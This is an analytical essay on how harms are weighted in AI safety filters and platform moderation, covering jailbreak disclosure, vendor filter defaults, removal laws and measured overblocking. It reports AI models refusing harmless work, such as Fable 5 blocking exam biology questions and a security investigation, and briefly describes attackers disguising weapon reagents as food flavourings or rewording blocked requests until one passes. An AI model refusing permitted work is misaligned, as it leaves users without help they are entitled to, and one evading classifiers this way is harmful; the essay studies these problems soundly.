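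The security organisation OWASP has been developing a broader system, AIVSS, which also covers problems such as corrupted training data. Resilient Cyber favours moving jailbreak ratings to OWASP or a similar body, arguing that a scale run by the companies whose models it rates will lack credibility. Its author discloses being a founding member of AIVSS. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft are also represented there, so the move would reduce the developers' control but not remove it.

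### Should developers rate jailbreaks of their own models?

The developer is often the only party that can rate a jailbreak quickly. It can reproduce the technique, search its logs for people using it and test a fix without spreading dangerous outputs further. But it also has a reason to choose a low rating, because a severe jailbreak is embarrassing and, after June 2026, a developer might also fear losing the right to sell its model.

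In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) draw on the experience of FAR.AI, a non-profit run by Gleave that tests models for many of the leading developers before release. They write that developers listen to reports but dispute how severe the findings are, decide alone when to update their safeguards and don't guarantee that they will act. Developers also grade reports by unpublished rubrics, and a jailbreak that one company puts in its top category may hardly interest another.

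This is testimony from people who report jailbreaks, and they don't give figures for how often developers disagree with them or who turns out to be right. Researchers also have reasons to prefer high ratings, since a severe finding brings more attention and may bring more money. Still, no one else can judge these disputes while the rubrics are unpublished, which is a good reason to publish the rubrics whichever side is usually right.

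Confidentiality agreements make outside checks harder still. OpenAI and Anthropic both pay for jailbreaks that produce information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but researchers must agree not to discuss their findings without permission. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that these agreements may even stop a researcher from warning a second company about a jailbreak that also works on its model. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability-reporting programmes. Barton-Cooper says he emailed SpaceXAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

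Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is much more open than its weapons programme. Anyone can submit a finding without signing an agreement, tell other affected companies and publish the finding after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, but the programme doesn't pay. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between the programmes to outside pressure after the suspension rather than to the severity of the risks. Some of the weapons programme's secrecy may also be due to the fact that a leaked weapons recipe can't be patched the way a software flaw can. That would justify withholding the outputs and full prompts, but not the rating.

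The CJS draft gives outsiders a published set of criteria, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave support it. A developer that wants to play down a jailbreak could still do so by assigning low scores, despite the draft's rule against lowering a calculated level. The score for capability gain is the most important because a zero there ends the scoring, and it depends on which existing tools the developer chooses for comparison. In June, Anthropic chose the comparison models and ran the tests. It named the models, which helps, and a rule requiring developers to publish the comparison along with the rating would let others repeat more of the work.

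Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose letting researchers appeal to an independent expert. If a developer overruled the expert, its leadership would have to approve the decision, and the developer would include the decision in published statistics. In the long run, they want an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, rate them by a common standard and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. Their model is the CERT Coordination Center, which has done similar work for software vulnerabilities since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to that centre.

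An independent rating would have helped both sides in the Fable dispute, because officials had little reason to take Anthropic's word that the jailbreak was minor. But it would have had to arrive very quickly, since users lost access only about 24 hours after Amazon called the administration.

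## Who sets the weights

Anthropic rated the Fable 5 jailbreak itself because nobody else had the job, and most severity judgments come about the same way. On a social media platform, the policy team writes the rules and decides which violations moderators should handle first. If a moderation system multiplies a post's expected views by its severity, the platform has to supply the severity value. AI developers make a similar choice when they decide which class of harm to guard against most heavily. Software vendors, their customers and legislators also rank harms, usually without calling the rankings weights.

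### Defaults in commercial filters

A business that buys a filter also gets the vendor's ranking of harms. Microsoft's default setting for the OpenAI models it hosts blocks prompts and answers that its Azure filter rates medium or above for hate, violence, sexual content or self-harm. Medium starts at level 4 on the filter's seven-point scale.

A single cut-off makes sense only if a level means the same thing in every category, and Microsoft's examples suggest it doesn't. Level 5 for violence includes instructions for killing a stranger, while level 5 for sexual content includes erotic stories and accounts of consensual bondage. An evaluator who used these levels as weights would count a missed erotic story as heavily as a missed murder guide.

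The software company WSO2, which offers a connector to Microsoft's filter, lists separate cut-offs of 3 for self-harm, 4 for hate and violence, and 5 for sexual content. The stricter cut-off for self-harm would block some requests for help. Microsoft's example of self-harm at level 3 is someone who has thoughts of self-harm after a friend's suicide and asks for advice.

Customers can change Microsoft's defaults within limits. Any customer can choose a low, medium or high threshold, but turning the filters off requires Microsoft's approval. For AI features built into Windows, Microsoft doesn't offer the most permissive setting. Microsoft's documentation contradicts itself on whether the filter blocks level 3 content.

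Google leaves more to the customer. *Safety settings*, Google's guide for Gemini API developers, says the adjustable filters are off by default on recent models because Google considers those models safe enough without them. A developer who turns them on can't use them to weight severity, since they block content based only on how likely it is to be harmful. Filters against content that endangers children are always on. On its enterprise platform, Google also has a fixed filter for sensitive personal information, while the filter for dangerous content is optional. The model's own training should make it refuse to give bomb instructions, so this difference doesn't mean Google considers a leaked identity number worse.

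Moderation API combines all of a customer's policies into one severity score, which it calls "opinionated". Illicit content ranks above hate, and hate ranks above swearing. The company suggests customers might block anything above 90% and review anything above 50%. It explains the order but doesn't give the weights, so a customer can't tell how many hateful posts count as much as one illicit post. The order is also debatable. If "illicit" includes a small cannabis sale, many people would rank such a sale below racist abuse, and Jiang and colleagues' survey found that countries disagreed widely about cannabis sales.

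### Policies written by the deployer

A company that dislikes the vendors' rankings can write its own. In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of openly available models that label content according to a written policy. With them, a game studio could tolerate graphic violence but treat any sexual approach to a child as an emergency, without training a new classifier.

The models don't apply policies very reliably. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test in which each model had to apply several policies at once, and an answer counted as correct only if every label was right. The larger model scored 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6%, compared with 52.2% for a similar model that OpenAI uses internally. This scoring is strict, so accuracy on each policy could be much higher. If mistakes on different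 policies were independent, 46.3% would mean an accuracy of about 86% per policy with five policies, or 93% with ten. A deployer who wants several levels of severity would still need to test the model on its own labelled examples, because a model can correctly label content as breaking a rule and still get the severity wrong.

OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform its models, and that its models may be too slow and expensive to check everything on a platform. OpenAI itself uses smaller classifiers to select the content its internal model assesses. A deployer that used a vendor's classifier for this first step would apply its own policy only to the content that classifier selected.

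### What priority lists imply

Legislators rarely state how much worse one kind of content is than another, but they do tell companies which kinds to prioritise. The UK's *Online Safety Act 2023* requires services that host users' content to take down any illegal content swiftly once they know about it. For "priority illegal content", they must also take proportionate measures to prevent users from encountering it and to minimise how long it stays up.

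The priority level includes over 130 offences, according to an overview of illegal harms hosted by DRCF, a forum of UK regulators. They fall into groups that include terrorism, child sexual exploitation, hate and fraud. Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* reports that two more took effect on 8 January 2026: encouraging or assisting serious self-harm, and cyberflashing, which includes sending people unwanted intimate images.

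The Act does little to rank the offences within this level. A service's terms must address terrorism and child sexual exploitation separately from the rest, but the general test is proportionality, which depends on the company's size and capacity and on a risk assessment that covers the severity of the potential harm. Since the company carries out that assessment, Parliament has left much of the weighting to it.

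### What deadlines and fines imply

Deadlines and fines at least come as numbers. The main ones for terrorist content and for intimate images shared without consent are as follows.

| Law | Content | What starts the clock | Time limit | Maximum or standard penalty |
|---|---|---|---:|---|
| EU Regulation 2021/784 | Terrorist content | An order from a national authority | 1 hour | Up to 4% of global revenue for regular breaches |
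| UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 | Intimate images | A report to the service | 48 hours | Up to 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue |
| US Take It Down Act | Intimate images | A valid removal request | 48 hours | $53,088 per violation |

The penalties come from The Brussels Times' *Online terrorist content to be removed within hour under new EU regulation*, the UK Government's *Tech firms will have to take down abusive images within 48 hours* and Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026).

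The EU rule has been in use the longest. EU countries issued more than 3,400 removal orders between July 2023 and October 2026, according to *EU enforces 3,400 orders to remove terrorist content in crackdown on extremism* (The Brussels Times, 2026), a report on an official evaluation published in November. The European Commission (2026) has said it will consider revising the regulation in light of that evaluation. In the US, the FTC (2026) began enforcing the 48-hour rule on 19 May 2026, after writing to remind 15 companies of it, including Meta, TikTok and X. The British duty became law on 29 April 2026 (Osborne Clarke, *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties*, 2026).

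Removal deadlines partly reflect how long a platform needs to verify a request. A platform in the EU receives an official order to remove specific terrorist content, while a platform in the UK or US has to check a request about an intimate image that may have been sent by anyone. The deadline for intimate images is 48 times as long, but the British government, which chose the 48-hour limit, also says that intimate image abuse should be treated with the same severity as terrorist content and child sexual abuse material.

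The fines don't produce a stable ranking either. For a company with $100 billion in revenue, the EU maximum is $4 billion, which equals the US penalty for about 75,000 violations. For a company with $1 million in revenue, the maximum is $40,000, which is less than the US penalty for one violation.

Child sexual abuse material shows most clearly that the strength of a law can differ from the severity of the harm it addresses. Most people put direct harm to children at or near the top of any severity ranking. But *Combating child sexual abuse* (European Parliament, 2026) describes an EU privacy exemption that lets electronic communication services search for this material voluntarily, and *EU Council renews interim measure to detect child sexual abuse online* (EUbusiness, 2026) reports that services were approved in July 2026 to resume these searches. Few lawmakers would dispute the harm, but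 they hesitate to go further because scanning would intrude on private messages. Their decision resembles the choice of a filter's threshold, which depends on the harm done by false blocks as well as by misses. Anyone who derived severity weights from the law would confuse severity with this choice of threshold.

The one-hour rule also covers only a small part of what authorities ask platforms to remove. Besides the 3,400 orders, EU countries sent almost 190,000 referrals, which are requests for a company to review content under its own rules and remove it voluntarily. The company therefore still made the decision in about 98% of cases.

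### Companies or legislatures

Companies can claim more expertise than legislators because they see new kinds of abuse first, and they can change a default setting in a day, while legislation takes much longer. The *Online Safety Act* made encouraging serious self-harm a crime in 2023, but this became a priority offence only in 2026. Many AI chatbots still fall outside the Act, although Osborne Clarke notes that ministers now have the power to extend it to them.

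Companies can act quickly, but they sometimes need prompting. In February 2026, the UK Government said that its criticism of intimate images shared on Grok, xAI's chatbot, had led to the removal of the function involved. Companies also have a financial interest in the weights. They lose revenue when a customer leaves after a false block, but much of the harm from a miss falls on people who have never paid them.

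Legislators have a better claim to settle conflicts between safety and free expression, since voters can remove them and courts can review what they do. But their categories are imprecise. Ecorys, a research consultancy, evaluated how the Netherlands applies the EU regulation and found that a substantial share of harmful online content falls outside the legal definition of terrorist content. Legislators also find it easier to add a priority than to remove one. If the British list keeps growing, it will become less useful to companies deciding what to review first.

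A reasonable division would have legislatures decide which harms belong in the top tier and how much error to tolerate there, and companies set the finer weights below it. Companies would then have to show their reasoning, which current laws only partly require.

### People harmed and people wrongly blocked

Victims have gained a more direct role in the past year. Under the Take It Down Act, a person whose intimate image appears online can request its removal, which the platform must complete within 48 hours, and can complain to the FTC if the platform does nothing. In the UK, ministers can appoint "trusted flaggers" to report such images. Both measures let victims decide when a platform has to act, though not how severe the harm is rated relative to other harms.

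People whose posts are wrongly removed mostly have a right to object afterwards. The EU regulation requires that users be told about a removal and allowed to contest it. Authorities in the Netherlands issued about 330 orders in 2024 and 2025, and Ecorys found no objections or appeals and no evidence of systematic removal of lawful content. This is reassuring about formal orders, but some users may not appeal because they don't know how or don't think it is worth the trouble.

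*Regulating online terrorist content* (2026), from the EU's agency for fundamental rights (FRA), is less reassuring about moderation in general. FRA interviewed 62 officials, company staff and experts from universities and civil society. It concluded that efforts against terrorist content can disproportionately affect Muslims and Arabic speakers, while far-right content often receives less scrutiny. The interviews are good evidence that the problem exists, but they can't show how common it is. The groups interviewed did not include users whose posts had been removed.

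A harm-weighted score can easily hide this kind of unfairness. Suppose 5% of harmless posts are in Arabic, and a filter blocks 4% of those but only 0.3% of the rest. Its overall false-positive rate is still about 0.5%, the same as for Filters A and B, but a harmless post in Arabic is 13 times as likely to be blocked. Evaluators could reveal this by reporting false blocks separately for the groups most likely to suffer them. Giving those blocks a higher weight would be harder to justify to everyone else, and the comparison doesn't require it.

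### One scale or many

Different services have good reasons to use different weights. A developer writing video game dialogue, to use Google's example, may want to allow more content rated as dangerous, while a children's charity would not. The differences between countries described earlier are another argument against a single global scale, especially one written by a few American companies.

Local weights make filters harder to compare, because a filter can score well under a game developer's weights and badly under a charity's. They also let a government or an employer treat criticism of itself as a serious harm. Google and Microsoft partly address this by setting minimum filtering that customers can't easily remove and letting them adjust the rest. A common standard is also most realistic for this minimum, since people in different countries agree most closely about the most extreme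 harms.

### Publication and gaming

The usual argument for keeping severity rules secret is that offenders will write content that scores just below the threshold. Microsoft publishes an example for every level, so a harasser can see that the default filter would allow a statement that some people need to be slapped (level 3) but block one that abuse victims deserve to be hit (level 4).

Some of this gaming is harmless or even welcome. If someone tones down a threat to a rude remark because they know where the published line is, the filter reduces harm without blocking anything. The danger comes from offenders who keep the harm and change only the wording, like the attackers who told Claude to call reagents food flavourings. They needed to know how the classifier recognised a dangerous request, and learning that a missed weapons request counted as 1,000 missed insults would have helped them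 very little.

Companies can therefore publish their severity weights and definitions while keeping detection details private. For the most dangerous categories, they could show exact thresholds only to auditors. Some filters need hardly any secrecy. Digital Watch's *UK strengthens Online Safety Act protections against intimate image abuse* reports a British requirement for services to compare uploads with digital fingerprints of known intimate images. Knowing how severe the images are considered would not help an offender evade that check.

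The *Online Safety Act 2023* already requires services to explain any technology they use to find illegal content proactively, and requires those in its Category 1 to summarise their risk assessments, including the severity of potential harm. These summaries need not include numbers, so a reader may learn that a company takes two harms seriously but not which one it gives more weight.

### Public input and a test of the weights

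Public consultations can influence these rules, but their results don't necessarily supply weights. A UK government consultation on children's wellbeing online, which closed in May 2026 with 70,000 responses, asked about options such as a minimum age for social media and limits on features like infinite scrolling. In preliminary results reported by Osborne Clarke, 89% of parents and carers supported a legal minimum age. Respondents chose to take part, so they may not represent parents in general. The figure also measures support for a restriction, which someone could favour without thinking social media is worse than any other harm.

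A randomly chosen panel could hear from victims and from people whose posts had been wrongly blocked, then answer the trade-off questions described earlier. The organisers could then publish the range and average of the weights, and evaluators could test whether the differences matter.

Suppose a platform, a victims' group and a free-speech group each propose weights for scoring Filters A and B, with a minor miss counting as 1. The last column shows how much weight each could give a false block before it would prefer no filter. All the weights are invented.

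| Who proposes the weights | Serious miss | Extreme miss | Better filter | Most a false block can count |
|---|---:|---:|---|---:|
| Platform | 3 | 20 | A | 0.21 |
| Victims' group | 10 | 100 | B | 0.46 |
| Free-speech group | 2 | 30 | B | 0.21 |

Only the platform prefers Filter A, and it would switch if it raised its weight on an extreme miss from 20 to 26, a difference small enough to negotiate. The groups could agree on the severity of extreme harm and still disagree about whether to run a filter, because that depends on how they weight a false block. The last column shows that if a false block is even half as bad as a minor miss, all three groups should reject both filters, including the victims' group with its much steeper weights.

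## Whether harm weighting leads to overblocking

All three groups in that example assign a penalty to false blocks. Critics of harm weighting fear that real operators will omit this penalty or set it far too low. Heavy penalties for misses would then lead to overblocking, which means blocking more harmless material than the harm prevented can justify.

### The incentive argument

The argument starts from Elkan's rule. Under this rule, an operator who counts one miss as equal to 999 false blocks would block any request with at least a 0.1% chance of being harmful. Right at that threshold, the filter blocks 999 harmless requests for each harmful one it stops. The ratio is better for requests above the threshold, but the threshold is still very low. In the example of Filters A and B, 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, so the average request is already at the threshold, and the operator would block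 every request that looked even slightly worse than average.

The second step is that people notice missed attacks more than false blocks. When a filter allows a response that helps with an attack, reporters and courts can trace the harm to the operator. A false block usually affects one person, who may rephrase the request, try another service or give up. The operator's logs record the block, but someone has to review the request to find out that it was harmless.

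Suppose a miss is really as bad as 99 false blocks, which implies a threshold of 1%. If the operator counts only the one false block in ten that they hear about, a miss will seem as bad as 990 false blocks, and the threshold will fall to about 0.1%. If the operator counts no false blocks, the threshold will fall to zero and blocking everything will seem best.

Some of the scores described earlier would reward blocking or refusing everything. A filter that blocks everything has a severity-weighted recall of 100%, and a model that refuses everything has an expected harm of zero on Jin and colleagues' measure. Ordinary recall has the same flaw, so severity weights don't cause it, but they can make it worse because a weight of 1,000 on an extreme miss easily outweighs a small penalty for false blocks.

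### A law that fined only misses

Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG), which took effect in January 2018, came close to one-sided weighting. It covered social networks with at least two million registered users in Germany. After a complaint, they had 24 hours to remove obviously illegal content and usually a week to decide less obvious cases. They could be fined up to €50 million for systematic failure but faced no penalty for deleting legal content. Free-speech groups and the technology industry predicted that companies would delete anything doubtful.

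Echikson and Knodt (2018, *Germany's NetzDG*) examined the law's first six months and found no sign of mass deletion. Removal rates for the three largest platforms ranged from 10.8% at Twitter to 21.2% at Facebook. One reason may be that the fines applied only to systematic failures, so a company wasn't fined for an honest mistake about a single post. The law therefore put far less weight on one miss than the headline fine suggested.

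A low removal rate doesn't rule out overblocking. If only 5% of the complaints had concerned illegal content, a company that removed 21% would still have deleted mostly legal posts. HIIG, a German institute for internet research, concluded that little could be learned from the numbers alone in the companies' first reports. Echikson and Knodt found that Facebook made NetzDG complaints difficult to file and preferred to remove content under its own community standards, which reduced its exposure to the fines, and the 21.2% doesn't include those removals.

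The study may be biased in the opposite direction from most critics of the law. The Counter Extremism Project, which has criticised YouTube for leaving terrorist videos online, supported the research, and Knodt worked on its behalf.

Misses were a real problem before NetzDG. In early 2017, a German youth-protection organisation tested how platforms handled about 200 reported items each. YouTube removed 90%, Facebook 39% and Twitter 1%. According to humanxai (2026), the economists Rafael Jiménez Durán, Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz found in 2024 that posts became less hateful under NetzDG. Neither result shows how much lawful speech Germany lost in exchange. *New School Speech Regulation and Online Hate* notes that surprisingly little research has tested whether the law worked against hate speech, partly because researchers lack accessible data.

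### Deleted comments in three countries

The most direct evidence on lawful speech comes from The Future of Free Speech's *Preventing “Torrents of Hate” or Stifling Free Expression Online?* (2024). The think tank's researchers monitored 60 large Facebook pages and YouTube channels belonging to politicians and media outlets in France, Germany and Sweden. They checked for new comments every eight to ten minutes for two weeks in each country in summer 2023, and found that 43,497 of about 1.28 million comments later disappeared. Legal experts then judged samples of the deleted comments under each country's criminal law.

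The last column of this table is calculated from the other two.

| Platform and country | Share of comments deleted | Share of deleted comments that were legal | Legal comments deleted, as a share of all comments |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Facebook, Germany | 0.58% | 99.7% | 0.58% |
| Facebook, France | 1.19% | 92.1% | 1.10% |
| Facebook, Sweden | 0.46% | 94.6% | 0.44% |
| YouTube, Germany | 11.46% | 98.9% | 11.33% |
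| YouTube, France | 7.23% | 87.5% | 6.33% |
| YouTube, Sweden | 4.07% | 94.6% | 3.85% |

The Future of Free Speech suggests that NetzDG could explain why Germany has the highest share of legal comments among those deleted. The last column only partly supports this. German YouTube channels lost the most legal comments, but French Facebook pages lost almost twice as large a share as German Facebook pages.

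The law also affects the percentages. In France it is an offence to defame the president, members of parliament and other public bodies, so some comments that would be legal elsewhere are illegal there. An earlier Danish study by some of the same organisations found that 98.9% of the comments deleted from five media outlets' Facebook pages were legal. That matches the figure for German YouTube, although NetzDG didn't apply in Denmark.

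The think tank also suggests that removing too much legal content may be a bigger problem than leaving up illegal content. Its data can't support that comparison, because the legal experts judged only deleted comments. Nobody knows how many illegal comments stayed up on the same pages.

"Legal" is also much broader than "harmless". The legal comments included phishing attempts, hate speech that fell short of a crime, and messages in languages that few of the page's readers would understand. On average, more than 56% of the deleted comments were ordinary expressions of opinion, with no insults or hate speech, which is better evidence of overblocking. But the researchers couldn't tell whether the platform, the page's administrator or the commenter had deleted a comment, so an opinion that its writer deleted to correct a typo would count toward that figure.

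According to the report, Meta found between 88.8% and 94.8% of the content it acted on itself, without waiting for a user's complaint. These figures don't show what share of the missing comments Meta removed. Even for comments that the platforms did delete, fines are only one possible cause. Tech Policy Press, in an article about the findings, also lists the platforms' own expanding hate-speech rules, pressure from civil society and the media, and worries about reputation.

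### The requests Fable 5 blocks on purpose

Anthropic announced that it would deliberately block some harmless requests to Claude Fable 5. It trains the model's cybersecurity classifiers to distinguish four categories of use.

| Category | Examples | What Anthropic intends |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware; sabotaging power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing; developing exploits | Block until it can limit access to people it trusts |
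| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems; finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging; installing patches; analysing malware | Allow, though some blocks will happen by mistake |

The blocks in the last two rows come from the safety margin. The threshold for blocking is low, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch so that fewer harmful requests would get through. Anthropic admitted in its launch announcement that the safeguards were "stricter than would be ideal". Dianne Na Penn, its head of product management, research and labs, told Fortune (2026) that the company knew it would block some benign requests at first and was already working on improvements.

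Anthropic has chosen to accept many false blocks for each miss it prevents, but hasn't published a figure. The second row of the table also obscures some of the harm from overblocking. Anthropic acknowledges that security professionals routinely do penetration testing and exploit development, yet under its policy, blocking a legitimate tester counts as correct. A false-positive rate calculated from these categories would therefore omit many of the blocks that users have most reason to object to.

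### Complaints from defenders and researchers

Bianco (2026), writing for Cisco's threat research group Talos, argues in *The safety penalty* that defenders lose time whenever a model refuses to unscramble malware or explain a working exploit, while attackers can choose a model with fewer restrictions. His main example is from July 2026, when an OpenAI model under test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face's usual cloud model refused to help investigate, so the company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and the switch delayed its response.

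Bianco gives no figures for how often this happens and doesn't name the model that refused. The case still shows why applying the same penalty to every false block is too crude. A refusal to explain an exploit may waste ten minutes of a student's time, but during a break-in it may help the intruder.

Other complaints come from people whose work resembles a dangerous subject. The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* reports that Mike Famulare, who studies the spread of disease at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling, found that Fable 5 switched to an older model at the start of almost every session, even when his only message was "hello!". The cause isn't clear from his report, and one account is little evidence of how common the fault was. But The Register points out that a small percentage of an estimated 18 to 30 million users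 is a lot of people.

After AI researchers complained, Anthropic began revealing when it downgraded requests about building frontier models. The software developer Simon Willison welcomed the change but wanted the company to drop this category of refusals entirely. In a statement reproduced in Hacker News' *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, Anthropic warned that users would see more false positives for a time, because a visible safeguard is easier to work around. An attacker who can see each block can keep rewording a request until one version gets through, so Anthropic widened the filter to compensate.

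### Measured rates of false blocks

Published figures for Fable 5 at launch range from under 5% to nearly 100%, mostly because they measure different things. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reports Anthropic's figure that the model fell back to an older one in under 5% of sessions. That figure includes correct blocks, and a session can contain many requests.

Independent testers found higher rates on harder material. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Artificial Analysis recorded a fallback on roughly 8% of the tasks in its main index, mostly science questions. Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of the biology and cybersecurity questions in its tests. Vals AI published two sets of scores, one that included the older model's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. The difference between the two sets is a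 useful measure of how much the fallback helps users.

Specialised over-refusal benchmarks, of which XSTest and OR-Bench are early examples, contain harmless questions that sound dangerous. With Fable 5, ordinary exam questions were enough to trigger false positives. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* used 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard test of academic knowledge, with 15 from each of eight subjects.

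| Subject | Questions blocked (of 15) |
|---|---:|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

Fable 5 blocked 43 of the 120 questions (36%), including one about natural selection in giraffes. The older Claude Opus 4.8 answered all 120. Half of the subjects were close to biology or chemistry, so the 36% isn't an estimate of the rate for ordinary users. With only 15 questions per subject, the difference between high-school biology and virology could also be due to chance.

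Anthropic was deliberately blocking almost all biology queries at the time, so the classifier was working roughly as intended, although the report on the test describes the biology blocks as a misfire. On computer security, MMLU's questions cover textbook facts, which Anthropic means to allow, while Vals AI's questions may have been more practical. This could explain why the two results seem inconsistent.

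Anthropic has since loosened the filters. It cut biology fallbacks by 85% in August, and it told users of its coding tool to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards on Fable 5.1, released in September. The 60% figure covers all interventions, and some of those that disappeared may have been correct, but Logan Kelly, who reported it on the blog of the software vendor Waxell, treats it as a fall in false positives.

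A safer model doesn't have to refuse more harmless requests. In Hu's tests, gpt-4.1-mini beat OLMo on both safety and over-refusal. tianpan.co (2026), a blog on AI engineering, is more pessimistic and concludes that current methods can't deliver safety without over-refusal. It cites a study in which the two had a rank correlation of 0.89 across models. That correlation shows that developers mostly chose different points on a similar trade-off, but it doesn't rule out a better classifier that improves both.

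### Weights that loosen a filter

Supporters of weighting reply that proper weights should make a filter more lenient towards minor harm. With the penalties used earlier for single requests (1 for a false block or a minor miss, 1,000 for an extreme miss), a filter should block minor harm when it is more than 50% likely and extreme harm when it is more than about 0.1% likely. The next table uses invented numbers to compare this filter with one that blocks anything at least 5% likely to be harmful, whatever the severity.

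| Requests | Chance of harm | With one 5% threshold | With weighted thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 10%, minor | 18,000 false blocks | 2,000 minor misses |
| 1,000 | 0.5%, extreme | 5 extreme misses | 995 false blocks |

Weighting cuts false blocks from 18,000 to 995 and stops all five extreme requests, but it misses 2,000 minor ones. With these penalties, the total falls from 23,000 to 2,995.

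The result depends on the traffic. If 30,000 requests, rather than 1,000, had a 0.5% chance of extreme harm, the weighted filter would make 29,850 false blocks, more than the single threshold did. A general AI model that gets a steady stream of harmless biology questions probably resembles this case, while a forum full of rude remarks resembles the original one.

The operator also has to both tighten the filter for extreme harm and loosen it for minor harm. An operator who only tightens it, and keeps the old 5% threshold for minor harm, ends up with 18,995 false blocks in the first case. This is a real risk, because loosening a filter means accepting blame for insults it used to stop.

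### Weaker answers and verified users

Another way to limit overblocking is to make each false block less harmful, as Fable 5 does by switching to a weaker Opus model. The weaker model still answers harmless users but gives dangerous ones less help.

Suppose a refusal costs a harmless user 1, a weaker answer costs 0.1, and a full answer to an extreme request does 1,000 units of harm. If the weaker model would do 5% as much harm, or 50 units, then sending a request to it beats giving a full answer when

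950p > 0.1(1 − p)

where p is the chance that the request is harmful. Refusing outright beats the weaker answer when

50p > 0.9(1 − p)

The best policy is then to give a full answer when the chance that a request is harmful is below about 0.01%, a weaker answer between 0.01% and 1.8%, and no answer above that. If refusal were the only alternative to a full answer, the threshold would be about 0.1%. A harmless request with an estimated 0.5% chance of being harmful therefore gets a weaker answer instead of a refusal, which is an improvement, but one with an estimated 0.05% chance gets a weaker answer instead of a full one. Because a weaker answer does less damage than a refusal when the request is harmless, it is justified at lower probabilities of harm, so the number of interventions could rise even as the total expected loss falls.

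Whether a weaker answer is a tenth as bad as a refusal depends on how the fallback works. Anthropic keeps the conversation on the older model after a switch. Users can change back, but the original request may trigger the filter again, so one false block can affect an entire conversation. Businesses that use Fable 5 through Anthropic's API have to set up the fallback themselves, and until they do, a blocked request gets no answer. In the MMLU test, which ran through the coding tool, a block appeared as an error message. According to the test report, one such error could halt a job involving several AI agents.

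Some users pay for false blocks. To discourage coordinated attacks, Anthropic charges for requests that its biology filter stops before the model produces anything, but it doesn't charge for requests that its cybersecurity filter stops at that stage. It says the filters that trigger a charge have its lowest false-positive rates, but doesn't give the rates. Anthropic therefore loses revenue from early false blocks in cybersecurity, which gives it a reason to reduce them, while in biology the user bears part of the cost.

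Verified access lowers the probability that a request is harmful. Suppose a request about a virus has a 1% chance of being harmful when an unknown user sends it. If the odds are 100 times lower for a verified researcher, the chance falls to about 0.01%, well below a refusal threshold of 0.1%. The operator can then answer the researcher and refuse everyone else without changing any weights.

Anthropic runs a Life Sciences Verification Program that gives professionals access to several models with more permissive biology safeguards, and a separate programme for security work with its Opus models. For Opus 5 and 5.5, Anthropic also considers signs of an account's trustworthiness, so some users don't have to apply. These measures help professionals whose employers can vouch for them more than they help students or independent researchers, and an attacker who steals a verified account gets the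 same access as its owner. The measures also don't help the high-school student asking about giraffes, who needs a more accurate classifier.

### Commercial pressure in both directions

The incentive argument rests on the assumption that misses hurt operators much more than false blocks do. But a company that refuses too much loses customers. Bianco advises security teams to track how often their models refuse and to keep an alternative ready, and he notes that open-weight models have nearly caught up. Anthropic has repeatedly loosened its filters, the German platforms rejected most NetzDG complaints, and Meta relaxed its content rules in 2025, all of which is consistent with this pressure.

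Commercial pressure also contributed to the overblocking. Anthropic said in August that waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months. Using a very broad filter let it release the model sooner to users outside biology. Biology users were probably little worse off than they would have been with a delay, since they could still use the older models. But a developer in a hurry may choose to release a model with a crude filter rather than wait for a better one.

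Market pressure also gives some false blocks more weight than others. A large customer that cancels a contract will get attention, but a blocked disease modeller or a person whose comment is removed has much less influence, however serious the loss.

### How to tell whether a filter overblocks

Harm weighting leads to overblocking mainly when a score gives weight to missed harms but not to false blocks. A score that counts both can lead to a stricter filter, a looser one or no filter at all. Even a large number of false blocks isn't necessarily overblocking. If a miss is as bad as 999 false blocks, blocking 999 harmless requests to stop one harmful one is a fair trade.

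Steep weights can cause overblocking even when the operator correctly judges how bad each kind of error is, because they lower the blocking threshold to probabilities that are very hard to estimate. If a classifier assigns a 0.1% chance of harm to requests whose true chance is 0.001%, an operator who blocks those requests will block 99,999 harmless ones for each harmful one while believing the number is 999.

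An operator can test for overblocking by reviewing a random sample of the requests that the filter only just blocked. If reviewers find nothing harmful among 3,000, the operator can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of such requests are harmful, and that the threshold is too strict for a weight of 999. The reviewers would need expertise, since a weapons maker and a vaccine researcher may send the same words. When they can't tell who is asking, they could at least record how much an answer would have helped someone with bad intentions.

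The operator also needs to estimate how much harm a false block does. It could ask a random sample of blocked users what they were trying to do, how much time they lost and whether they found the answer elsewhere. Relying on complaints would miss users who gave up without reporting the block.

Anthropic could answer part of the question with data it probably already has. It has published how much blocking fell each time it loosened a filter, but not how many of the newly allowed requests were harmful. If almost none were, the original margin was far too wide, at least in hindsight. For social media, the equivalent would be for the legal experts to judge a random sample of the comments that stayed up, and for the platforms to disclose who deleted the rest.

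## What content moderation on platforms shows

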